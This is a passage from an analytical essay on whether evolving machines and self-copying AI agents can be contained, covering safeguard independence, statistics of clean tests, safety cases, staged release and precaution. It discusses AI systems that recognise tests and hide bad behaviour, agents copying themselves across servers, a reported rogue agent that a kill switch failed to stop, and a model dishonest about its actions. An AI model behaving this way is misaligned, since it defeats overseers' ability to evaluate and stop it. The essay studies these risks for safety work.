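If two independent safeguards each fail in one cell in 100 million, both should fail in one cell in 10,000 trillion. Mandell's strain with one natural dependence came close to the first figure, with 8.97 escapees per billion cells. When the researchers removed a second gene, so that the cells also needed another nutrient, the rate was still 8.79 per billion. Assuming that the second dependence was as strong as the first and multiplying the two rates would have overestimated the protection by a factor of about a hundred million.

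The synthetic strains had a similar weakness at first. One strain with two redesigned enzymes produced no colonies for three days, but some appeared between the fourth and seventh days. The researchers read the genomes of seven escapees, three from this strain and four from a strain with only one of the redesigned enzymes. All seven had damage to Lon, a protein that breaks down misfolded proteins. Cells without bipA sometimes use a natural amino acid instead, which produces a few misshapen enzymes. Lon normally destroys these, but without it enough remained to keep the cell alive. Deleting the gene for Lon also let cells with the other redesigned enzyme escape, so one mutation could defeat both safeguards.

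The researchers then reduced the cells' ability to use natural amino acids in place of bipA. In the strain with one redesigned enzyme, this cut escapes after seven days more than 200-fold. After they added the second enzyme, they detected no escapes in 14 days. *Xenobiology for the Biocontainment of Synthetic Organisms* reports that yeast cells that depended on a synthetic amino acid escaped mainly by losing a system that destroys faulty genetic messages. In both organisms, cells escaped by losing a normal quality-control system that the safeguards depended on.

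Engineers who want independent safeguards therefore have to work out what each one relies on. Ellery and Eiben's two supply switches look fairly independent, since a machine that found a substitute for salt would still need tungsten. Their fixed networks, receive-only radios and error correction are less independent, because the parent machine builds all three and a fault in its assembly arm might damage them all.

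Mandell's team also found a way to choose safeguards that work well together. The two redesigned enzymes in their best pair tolerated different natural amino acids at the altered position, one preferring leucine and the other tryptophan, so a change that rescued one was likely to harm the other. Escapees grew faster when both enzymes tolerated leucine. Machine designers could similarly look for safeguards that a lineage could defeat only through incompatible changes.

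Safeguards can also fail one after another without anyone noticing. One mutation that helped a redesigned enzyme work without bipA did no harm while bipA was available, so cells could carry it undetected until someone cut off the supply. Similarly, a robot might already be able to work without the controlled part but still accept it. To find such a robot, inspectors would have to regularly withhold the part from a sample of robots.

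Chen and colleagues caution that predictions of escape rates, including those for engineered soil bacteria, still rest on strong assumptions, which researchers need to check against measurements of what mutations do. Ellery and Eiben argue that partial control of evolving machines is "more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion of control. The results from microbes support the warning about illusion, but not the claim that partial control is generally worse than none. Dependence on one natural nutrient still stops all but one cell in about 110 million, which is much better than no control as long as nobody believes the escape rate is one in 10,000 trillion.

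### People who hesitate to use the switch

Safeguards that people operate share a weak point most often. Suppose a company has two shutdown switches, and each fails independently once in a thousand uses. Both will fail together once in a million uses. But if the same managers control both switches and fail to act in one emergency out of ten, the shutdown will fail about one time in ten, and a third switch would hardly change that.

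People may hesitate to use the kill switch partly because they are fond of the robots. Eiben and colleagues warn that this could happen with a whole robotic species as well as a favourite robot, because human brains evolved to respond to people and familiar animals. A company could reduce the problem by leaving the decision to staff who never meet the robots, although those staff would know less about how the robots behave.

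People may also come to believe that the population deserves protection. Eiben's group suggests they might because the robots reproduce, which many biologists treat as the line between living and non-living things, and because the robots are products of evolution rather than of human design alone. People might then feel obligations to them like those they feel towards whales or dogs, and regard using the kill switch as killing rather than switching off a machine. These are weak arguments for moral status. It is wrong to torture a mule even though it cannot reproduce, and nobody objects to deleting computer worms, which can. A robot's ability to suffer would be a much better reason to protect it. However, people could still delay a shutdown if enough of them accepted the weaker arguments.

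The freeze switch is a partial answer, because someone who would refuse to destroy ten thousand robots might still agree that nobody should build any more. If the robots wear out within a few years, the population would then end without anyone switching one off. This would be too slow if the robots were already hurting people, so the owners would need to decide, before anyone grew attached to the robots, what harm would justify destroying them.

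Operators have a financial reason to delay a shutdown even when they feel nothing for the machines. A company that stops its agents loses their work at once, while the disaster it prevents might not have happened anyway. Delay is more dangerous when a lineage grows quickly. If 20 escaped agents double in number every nine hours and the managers take three days to agree on a shutdown, there will be 5,120 agents by then. Commercial pressure can also weaken a safeguard long before an emergency. The developers of the yeast that needs a synthetic amino acid admit that supplying it makes large-scale production expensive. Owners of machines that need a controlled part would have a similar reason to look for a cheaper substitute or to keep a large stock beside the machines. Either would make cutting off the supply less effective.

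Machines could be designed to stop reproducing unless people act to let them continue. A kill switch works only if someone presses it, whereas bacteria that need the synthetic amino acid bipA stop growing unless someone keeps supplying it. Machines could likewise need a new permit for each generation, signed with a key that expires after a few days. If managers hesitated, reproduction would stop. The company would still be tempted to renew the permits automatically, so the key would be safer with a regulator that earns nothing from the machines.

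## Whether low risk can be shown before release

A regulator that issues a permit for each new generation of machines needs evidence before it issues the first permit. Developers are most likely to offer a long series of tests in which nothing went wrong.

### What a clean record proves

If each copy has a chance p of failing, n copies will all work with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a fairly dangerous design can pass a test by luck. To allow for this, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean record would turn up only one time in 20:

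(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is almost exactly p = 3/n. A developer who has seen no failures in n copies can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. One failure among the n copies would raise that bound to about 4.7/n.

| Clean copies | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at a million copies a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 9 hours |
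| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 1 year |
| 1 billion | 1 in 333 million | 1,000 years |
| 3 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 3 million years |

The last row is the limit a population of this size would have to meet to keep its yearly risk of an established escape at one in a million.

Software developers can run many tests at once, but even with a million servers, testing three trillion copies for a minute each would take just under six years. At one to two dollars an hour for each server, that would cost $50 billion to $100 billion. A minute is also too short to see what an agent does in a nine-hour working life, and full-length tests on the same servers would take about 3,000 years.

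Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered flight software that may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and testers can rarely afford more than ten. Running the tests faster than real time would help only with systems that handle few inputs. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that received one input a month would need 16 days of testing, but flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right.

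Fixing the faults that testing reveals doesn't close the gap either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Extrapolating from this trend, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The remaining faults are rare because the common ones show up early. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

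Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer should expect after a clean test. If the observer knew nothing about the system beforehand, and it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failures. Even odds for a billion hours would require a billion such hours of testing. Someone with good reason to trust the system can be more optimistic, but they could expect a million safe hours after a thousand-hour test only if they had believed nearly the same thing before the test.

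Developers might cite their past success as a reason to expect low risk from a new product. By one formula, a company whose method has worked n times out of n should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will fall short. Complex software can be very reliable, and the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this from using a great many switches, and could not have known it before they installed the first.

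In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited the question and found that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the program that checks the answers is correct. If that program overlooked one kind of escape, three trillion clean results would provide no evidence about that kind. They also argued that no single numerical limit applies to all software, because a protection system of a few lines leaves much less room for doubt than air traffic control software does.

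### Evidence that goes out of date

Reliability estimates become much less certain whenever programmers change the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failure. In an evolving population, every inherited change makes reliability estimates much less certain in the same way, and often nobody has examined the change.

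Suppose the company's thousand coding agents have made a million copies in a year without a failure. If the copies are identical in every way that matters, the company can claim a failure rate below three in a million. But if each generation may differ from the last, only the thousand agents now running count as evidence about the present generation. The company can then claim only a rate below three in a thousand, even after another decade without failures.

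Butler and Finelli noticed a milder version of this difficulty. Their calculations assume that the chance of failure stays constant over time. If it changes, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest. Butler and Finelli thought this was unrealistic, since even a constant chance of failure was infeasible to estimate.

Most real populations would lie between the two extremes, because offspring resemble their parents in most respects. Evidence that an ancestor is safe applies to its descendants to the extent that they inherit the property that made it safe unchanged. If one copy in a hundred loses this property and no copy regains it, half the company's agents will lack it within a month, even if losing it brings them no advantage. The tests might not detect the loss for a while, because an agent that no longer obeys an order to stop looks normal until someone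 gives the order.

Testers therefore need to know whether today's agents have a property and how reliably it passes from parent to copy. The second question is easier to answer if testers prevent heritable changes between tests. If the company lets its agents alter their instruction files only once a month, a clean record can at least build up for a month before it stops being useful evidence.

### Systems that recognise a test

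Littlewood and Strigini stress that test results can predict a system's ordinary performance only if the test cases are statistically like those it will meet in use. A system that can tell tests from real use violates this condition, whether it reasons about being tested or has merely evolved to respond to some feature of the test, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

The loss of information can be large. If a system recognises a fraction d of its tests and always behaves well when it does, only the remaining tests say anything about its behaviour elsewhere, and the bound becomes

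3 / ((1 − d)n)

If a system hid its bad behaviour whenever it recognised a test, and it recognised 99 per cent of tests, three trillion clean tests would support an upper bound of one in ten billion on the chance of bad behaviour, instead of one in a trillion. If it recognised every test, the results would support no bound. The developer would also have to estimate the share of tests the system recognised, and a system that hid its bad behaviour might also hide that it had recognised a test.

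David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left the company in 2026, has warned that the latest models may behave well to score highly on alignment tests and then behave quite differently in use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. This is a warning rather than a measurement. The nearest direct observation comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The model may have recognised the evaluations, or they may have been too short or too narrow to reveal the failures. Either way, good results before deployment had made the model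 look safer than it was.

Bad safety test results are easier to trust than good ones, because a model that wanted to look safe would have no reason to fail. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The possibility that the model had recognised the tests did not weaken the case against releasing it.

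### What computability theory rules out

One alternative to testing a program is to analyse it and prove that it will never do harm. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that this is impossible in principle for a superintelligent machine. The argument builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

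No perfect harm checker can exist, meaning one that always determines correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. Suppose there were one. For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, so that T itself does no harm, and then carries out a harmful action if T stops. The new program would harm people if and only if T stops, so running the checker on it would reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, but no procedure can determine whether every program stops on every input.

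Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, would take the state of the world as its input, and would have at least one harmful action available. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let such a machine act. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to other properties, but they overstate it by saying that any non-trivial property of a program is undecidable. The theorem covers only properties of what a program computes. A checker can easily determine properties of the program's text, such as whether it is longer than a megabyte or carries a valid digital signature.

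The proof shows that no single method works for every program, but it leaves open whether any particular program can be verified. Anyone can check, for example, that a program that adds two numbers and stops will do just that. Alfonseca and colleagues provide another example, the busy beaver, which is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, yet mathematicians have found them for the simplest machines, those with up to five working states, though they settled the five-state case only in 2024. Such problems quickly get harder as the machines grow. By 2016, the record for six states belonged to a program that ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

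A regulator could also use an imperfect checker, by refusing every machine that the checker cannot prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a machine as containable only if the control stops it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. The regulator's checker might reject thousands of harmless designs, but the theorem does not rule out a checker that is right about every design it accepts. Developers would have to build machines simple enough to pass.

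Real computers also have limited memory, whereas Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory. No theorem forbids working through every state of a real computer to see where it leads, but the calculation would be hopeless because just 1,000 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰¹ different states.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, as they do for train scheduling, but argue that restricted machines could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is a claim about what people want from machines, and it has no support from the mathematics. It is somewhat persuasive for a language-model agent with a web browser, which can receive almost any text and take a huge range of actions. People could accept much tighter limits on robots that sort parcels.

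### Two broader arguments that control must fail

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a related concern from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand.

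An argument of this kind needs two premises. The first is that people can control a system only if they understand what it is doing well enough to notice when they should intervene. The second is that a sufficiently capable system will do things they cannot understand. If both are true, people lose control above some level of ability, whatever the system's goals are.

The first premise is too strong, because people can restrict a thing without understanding it. A farmer can keep a bull in a field without knowing how its brain works, and a company can cut the power to a server without knowing what the agent on it is planning. But unlike the bull, an agent might look for flaws in its restrictions or persuade people to lift them. Restrictions work only while the system can't get round them, so it matters a great deal how much more capable the system is than the people restricting it. Altman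 and Brockman accordingly propose adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Their argument supports a ceiling on capability, but it gives no reason to think that people cannot control robots with the intelligence of insects, although a swarm of those could be dangerous for other reasons.

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen base their argument, which they call "substrate-needs convergence", on evolution. The substrate is the physical material that makes up a machine. They imagine machinery that can mine, build and repair everything it needs without people. Such machinery would vary, and variants that made their surroundings more suitable for machines would last longer and spread. Machines and people need different surroundings. For example, people need water and oxygen, which corrode metal. If people could not detect and reverse every harmful change, conditions would eventually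 become lethal to them, even if no machine aimed at this.

One weakness is that a better environment benefits every machine in it. A machine that spent energy removing oxygen from the air would help its competitors as much as itself, and would fall behind those that spent the energy building offspring. Selection therefore doesn't automatically favour changes to the whole planet, but such changes can still happen as a by-product. Ancient bacteria that captured energy from sunlight released oxygen as waste, which over a very long time transformed the atmosphere and poisoned many other microbes. Factories that build more factories could similarly heat or pollute their surroundings without gaining anything from it.

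The argument also assumes machinery that supplies itself and reproduces without people. No such machinery exists, and people can stop the process by controlling a part it needs or by keeping its reproduction number below one. Even if the premises hold, it follows only that lethal conditions arrive eventually, and a regulator would need to know whether that means fifty years or fifty million. The argument is therefore a good reason to prevent self-sufficient machinery from arising, but it gives little reason to think that machines that depend on people must also produce lethal conditions.

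### Proofs that cover descendants

Unlike testing, a proof by induction can cover generations of agents that don't exist yet. Suppose the first agents have some property, and an agent with the property can start only copies that also have it. Then the second generation has it, so the third does too, and so on without end.

Proving that a language-model agent can never start a bad copy would be hard, because nobody can describe exactly what the model will do. Developers could instead prove something about a simpler program that does not evolve. Suppose the company's agents can start new agents only by sending a request to a small program, which starts at most 100 a day and accepts only instruction files with a valid signature. Engineers could prove that this program follows its rules whatever request it receives. These limits would then hold for every generation of agents, however clever or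 dishonest they became, as long as they had no other way to start copies.

To prove before release that a system's risk is low, engineers have to plan for the proof from the start. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if the system's design suits it. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend putting safety functions into separate, simple subsystems and keeping monitors as independent as possible of the systems they watch. This advice conflicts with the way companies build agents, which become more useful as they get more tools and more ways to start helper programs.

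Littlewood and Strigini see two problems with proofs. People and proof software make mistakes, although better techniques can reduce these. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of the machine and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Bridge engineers can allow for such errors by making a bridge stronger than the calculations require. Software has no equivalent safety margin, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much load.

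Engineers can include this doubt in the estimate of risk. Suppose the proof about the company's small program is flawless, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that agents have some other way to start copies. The proof does not cover that possibility, so to be cautious, assessors should assume that the safeguard would then fail, which puts its chance of failure at one in a thousand. To support a much smaller figure, they would need evidence about the computers and networks around the program, and most of that evidence would come from tests.

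British nuclear regulators dealt with such doubts by limiting how reliable they would assume software to be. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the regulators' guidelines in the early 1990s were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add a separate safety mechanism. A similar rule for evolving machines would let developers assume that a software safeguard reduces risk by only a modest factor. To reach a very low risk, they would need additional protection of a different kind, such as a part that the machines cannot make.

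### Safety cases

A safety case brings such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the coding agents, the main claim might be that the yearly chance of an established escape is below one in a million. It would rest on three smaller claims: only the small program can start agents, it accepts only signed files, and staff can stop all the agents within an hour. The company would support the first of these with attempts by outside experts to start an agent some other way, the second with a proof, and the third with regular drills.

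Setting the argument out like this helps a critic find its weakest part. In this example it is the first claim, because the experts' failure to find another way out doesn't prove that none exists. The format doesn't make the evidence any stronger. A safety case that claimed a one-in-a-trillion failure rate from a million clean copies would overstate what the evidence supports by a factor of about three million, however clearly it set out the argument.

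In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new and complex behaviour.

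According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal asks developers to stop rewarding models that score well by cheating, strengthen the isolated environments where models train, and watch the models' actions as they happen. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter, track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition at which work must stop. Tracking recognition would help with the unknown d in the formula for recognised tests, but the proposal covers only training, not internal or public deployment.

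Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Runs would pause automatically if nobody responded to an urgent alert in time. Under the principles, developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence. A model can pass on its habits in these ways without copying itself, so an inspector who looked only for copies would miss this kind of inheritance.

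All these reviewers work for the developer. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that four outside organisations would start examining its models and safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

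These assessments complement the safety cases, but they had produced no published verdict by late November 2026, so no independent body had publicly accepted an OpenAI safety case. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms that allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. He considers the four organisations good choices, but objects that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

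Independent review matters more for safety cases than for simple tests, because a safety case depends on judgement at many points. A company that has spent heavily on a training run has a reason to find each step of the case convincing. Outside assessors can also make mistakes, but they have less to lose by rejecting the case.

### Release in stages

If nobody can show in advance that the risk is low enough, developers can release a few copies, watch them, and release more only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI now moves a model through three stages (research, internal use and public release) and reviews its safety before each move to the next stage. It had already taken a similar approach to training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company delayed its largest planned run while it collected evidence from smaller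 ones.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an idea of how fast the stages can grow. If nothing else is known, the chance that the next m copies will all be clean after n clean ones is n/(n + m). After a thousand clean copies, that chance is 99 per cent for the next ten, 50 per cent for the next thousand and only 10 per cent for the next 9,000. Developers who want to be 99 per cent sure of each stage could therefore add only about 1 per cent to the total each time.

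Small steps do not make a failure less likely in the end. With the same assumptions, the chance of getting from a thousand copies to a million without any failure is one in a thousand, whether the developer takes one step or 700. But small steps mean that few copies are in use when the first failure occurs, so people can stop and learn from it. That works if a robot damages a wall, but not if the first failure is an escape that founds a growing lineage, because nobody can then return to the previous stage. Each stage therefore needs a boundary that still holds when the machines inside it misbehave.

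They also need someone with the authority and the means to stop. Under rules that OpenAI adopted in August 2026, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to copy themselves, so a lineage could produce one or two generations in the hour before anyone paused it.

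IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since installed a central control that stops research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of the order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so projects don't each have to provide their own switch. The article also reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. The pause shows that a company can halt valuable work, at least for a while, when it has evidence of a problem.

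A control of this kind works only on computers that the company operates, and it may fail when someone uses it. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson cites a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. By the rule of three, a developer would have to use a switch about 3,000 times without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. The developer would have to do this in conditions like those of a real emergency, and start again after any change to the machines that might affect how they respond.

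## When a system should not be released among people

A developer who cannot show that an evolving population is safe enough still has the option of not releasing it. For machines that reproduce with changes, the argument for refusal has four premises:

1. An escaped population could do serious harm that nobody could reverse.
2. Nobody can show before release that the controls will hold.
3. The people in danger have not agreed to it.
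4. People can get the benefits in a safer way, or can do without them.

The argument also relies on the moral principle that it is wrong to expose people to such a danger without their agreement when there is a reasonable alternative. Few people would reject this principle, so the dispute is mostly about the other premises, which are true of only some systems.

### Testing the premises

An escaped population could well be permanent. Boudry points out that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, and he expects AI systems that reproduced in the wild to be very hard to eradicate too. But he doesn't think they would end the world. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and the makers of computer viruses and of antivirus software have fought for decades without either side winning permanently.

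The comparison with parasites is reassuring only for machines that depend on people. Agents on stolen servers would lose their electricity if they wiped out the people who supply it. Machines that could mine, build and repair everything they needed would be competitors, and Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large animal species to extinction in the late Pleistocene. He answers that escaped AI would have to compete with tame AI rather than with large, dumb animals. That competition would protect people only if the tame AI were capable enough, and any escaped agents it missed would pass on whatever made them hard to catch.

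The second premise does not require anyone to prove that control will fail, so it matters who has to provide the evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares the 1992 Rio Declaration, which doesn't say who must provide it, with a statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The Wingspread rule suits evolving machines better, because the public might not be able to gather evidence against a population of them until it was loose.

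Developers can sometimes meet that burden, for example by proving that a simple program limits how many agents can start. Predicting what a population will turn into is much harder. Eiben and colleagues suggest using simulations to foresee how robots will evolve, but say that this is not yet possible for robots in the real world. They note that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being exact. But weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the weather that follows, whereas nobody has records of earlier robot populations to check a simulation against.

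Eiben's group also adopts a standard of "meaningful human control", which requires at least one person to understand how a process works and why it matters morally. The group says nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet it.

The third premise would rule out too much on its own. Nobody asks pedestrians to approve each new driver, but the law limits the danger and most pedestrians benefit from road transport. A village could similarly vote to accept robots in a fenced quarry in return for jobs. The Wingspread statement calls for an open, democratic process that includes everyone who might be affected. That is feasible for the quarry, but a lineage that could spread through the internet might affect almost anyone, and no authority can agree on behalf of the whole world.

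Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what people want evolution for. Engineers can evolve a design in a simulator, choose the version they like and build only that, as the GOLEM team did in 2000. They still get designs no engineer would have thought of, but the machines do not keep adapting where they work. Eiben and colleagues value continued adaptation for mines, nuclear power plants and other planets, where people cannot easily go. It is much less useful in a town, where a technician can replace a robot the same day.

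| System | Irreversible harm | Control shown to hold | Consent | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry robots that need a part from one factory | Unlikely | Partly, through drills that cut off the part | Possible, by local vote | Robots that do not reproduce |
| Agents whose model runs only on its developer's servers | Unlikely | Partly, through shutdown drills | Possible for customers, harder for others | A fixed number of agents |
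| Agents with an open-weight model that can rent their own servers | Possible | No | No practical way to obtain it | Agents that people start and pay for |

Only the agents in the last row meet all four premises. The quarry robots might still be too dangerous for ordinary reasons, such as pulling stones out of houses, but their owners could correct that mistake.

### How to weigh an unlikely disaster

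Suppose the agents in the last row would save 1,000 lives a year, but each year there is some chance that an escaped lineage kills a billion people. People who decide by expected value multiply each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best total. They would release the agents if the yearly chance of disaster were below one in a million.

Suppose that three experts put the chance at one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion, and a regulator trusts them equally. The average is about one in 3,000, which means 334,000 expected deaths a year, so the regulator refuses. This decision depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic expert's guess, because if she changed it to one in a million, the expected deaths would fall to 667 a year and the regulator would approve the release.

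It is less clear whether the ALARP rule would forbid the release. The rule requires people to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. The disaster would kill one person in eight, which puts each person's yearly risk at about 1 in 24,000, below HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE's limit on large accidents would forbid the release, but HSE did not intend that limit for disasters this large.

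If the regulator counted non-release as a precaution, ALARP would require it, because non-release would lead to 1,000 deaths a year but save an expected 334,000 lives. If the regulator considered only safeguards for agents already in use, the company might satisfy ALARP by installing all the reasonable ones. ALARP can therefore lead to refusal only if regulators apply it before accepting that the activity will go ahead.

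Neither rule works well when people cannot estimate the probabilities. They could then use maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, but this is too cautious to be a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth 7 or 6 depending on circumstances, and another is worth 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first option to avoid the 5, even if the second has a 99 per cent chance of bringing 15.

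The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

- they cannot estimate the likelihoods, or can do so only very unreliably;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees;
- the options they would reject have unacceptable possible outcomes;
- those outcomes are realistic.

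The agents that rent their own servers clearly meet the first and third conditions. They meet the second if agents that do not reproduce could save most of the 1,000 lives. The fourth is harder to judge. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that a catastrophe must be minimally plausible before it warrants precautions, a rule that another philosopher, Henry Shue, calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". David Resnik would accept scientific arguments based on precedent or analogy, even for a threat that people consider almost certain not to happen.

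By Resnik's standard, agents that spread without permission are a realistic threat, because Palisade's agents copied themselves across servers in four countries. Researchers had prepared those servers, however. There is much less evidence that a lineage could kill a billion people, since nobody has tested the steps that would lead to that. It would be easier to argue that a lineage could realistically disable hospitals, which many people would also find unacceptable.

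The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar position despite his reputation as a critic of precaution. In *Laws of Fear*, he calls the general principle incoherent because there are risks on every side and precautions create dangers of their own, but he would keep a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005), he suggests that regulators might do best to follow maximin when they cannot assign probabilities to a catastrophe. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adds that politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money at once and the benefits come much later. Managers deciding whether to withhold a profitable product face the same temptation.

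Some people doubt that a single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that his version of precaution matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that several practices drawn from navigation match them better. Regulators don't have to settle this question if different rules lead to the same decision.

### The value of waiting

A developer who holds the machines back can still release them later, but may be unable to take them back once they are released. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay to keep their options open, as an investor pays for the right to decide later.

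Suppose a population would bring benefits worth 1 unit a year for 50 years, but there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that it would become impossible to recall and do damage worth 1,000. Releasing it now has an expected value of 50 − 10 = 40. If five years of research would reveal for certain whether the population was dangerous, people could wait and release it only if it was safe. They would lose five years of benefits but avoid the damage, for an expected value of

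0.99 × 45 = 44.55

Waiting is therefore better, even though the population is probably safe. But if people learned nothing during the five years and then released it anyway, they would get 45 − 10 = 35, less than if they had released it at once. So the case for a temporary refusal is much stronger if someone uses the time to study the machines, for example by breeding them in a sealed laboratory and recording which traits spread.

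### The dispute over precaution

In July 2026, Müller and colleagues cited the Rio Declaration in support of acting on the worst outcome that experts consider possible, although the declaration does not go that far. They also find it alarming that Hendrycks and their own team, which includes one of the creators of the theory of major evolutionary transitions, came to similar intuitions that call for immediate regulation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because part of the team's argument draws on Hendrycks's paper.

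Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that the precautionary principle makes people ignore what they lose by refusing a technology. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution because countries burned fossil fuels instead. He also attributes tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth to the ban on Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine.

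In each of his examples, refusal left people with something worse: coal smoke, vitamin deficiency or a virus. For the objection to apply to evolving machines, he would need to name a comparable, ongoing harm that they could prevent and other machines could not. People also had a good deal of evidence about radiation and blood clots to weigh against these harms, but nobody has comparable evidence about a self-sustaining lineage of AI agents.

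A rule that gives weight to lost benefits can still lead to refusal. Under minimax regret, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a result and the best one achievable in the same circumstances. In the example of the 50-year population, refusing a harmless population would mean a regret of 50 units, while releasing a dangerous one would leave people at 50 − 1,000 = −950, a regret of 950. Minimax regret therefore favours refusal, and would favour release only if the benefits were larger than the net loss from a disaster.

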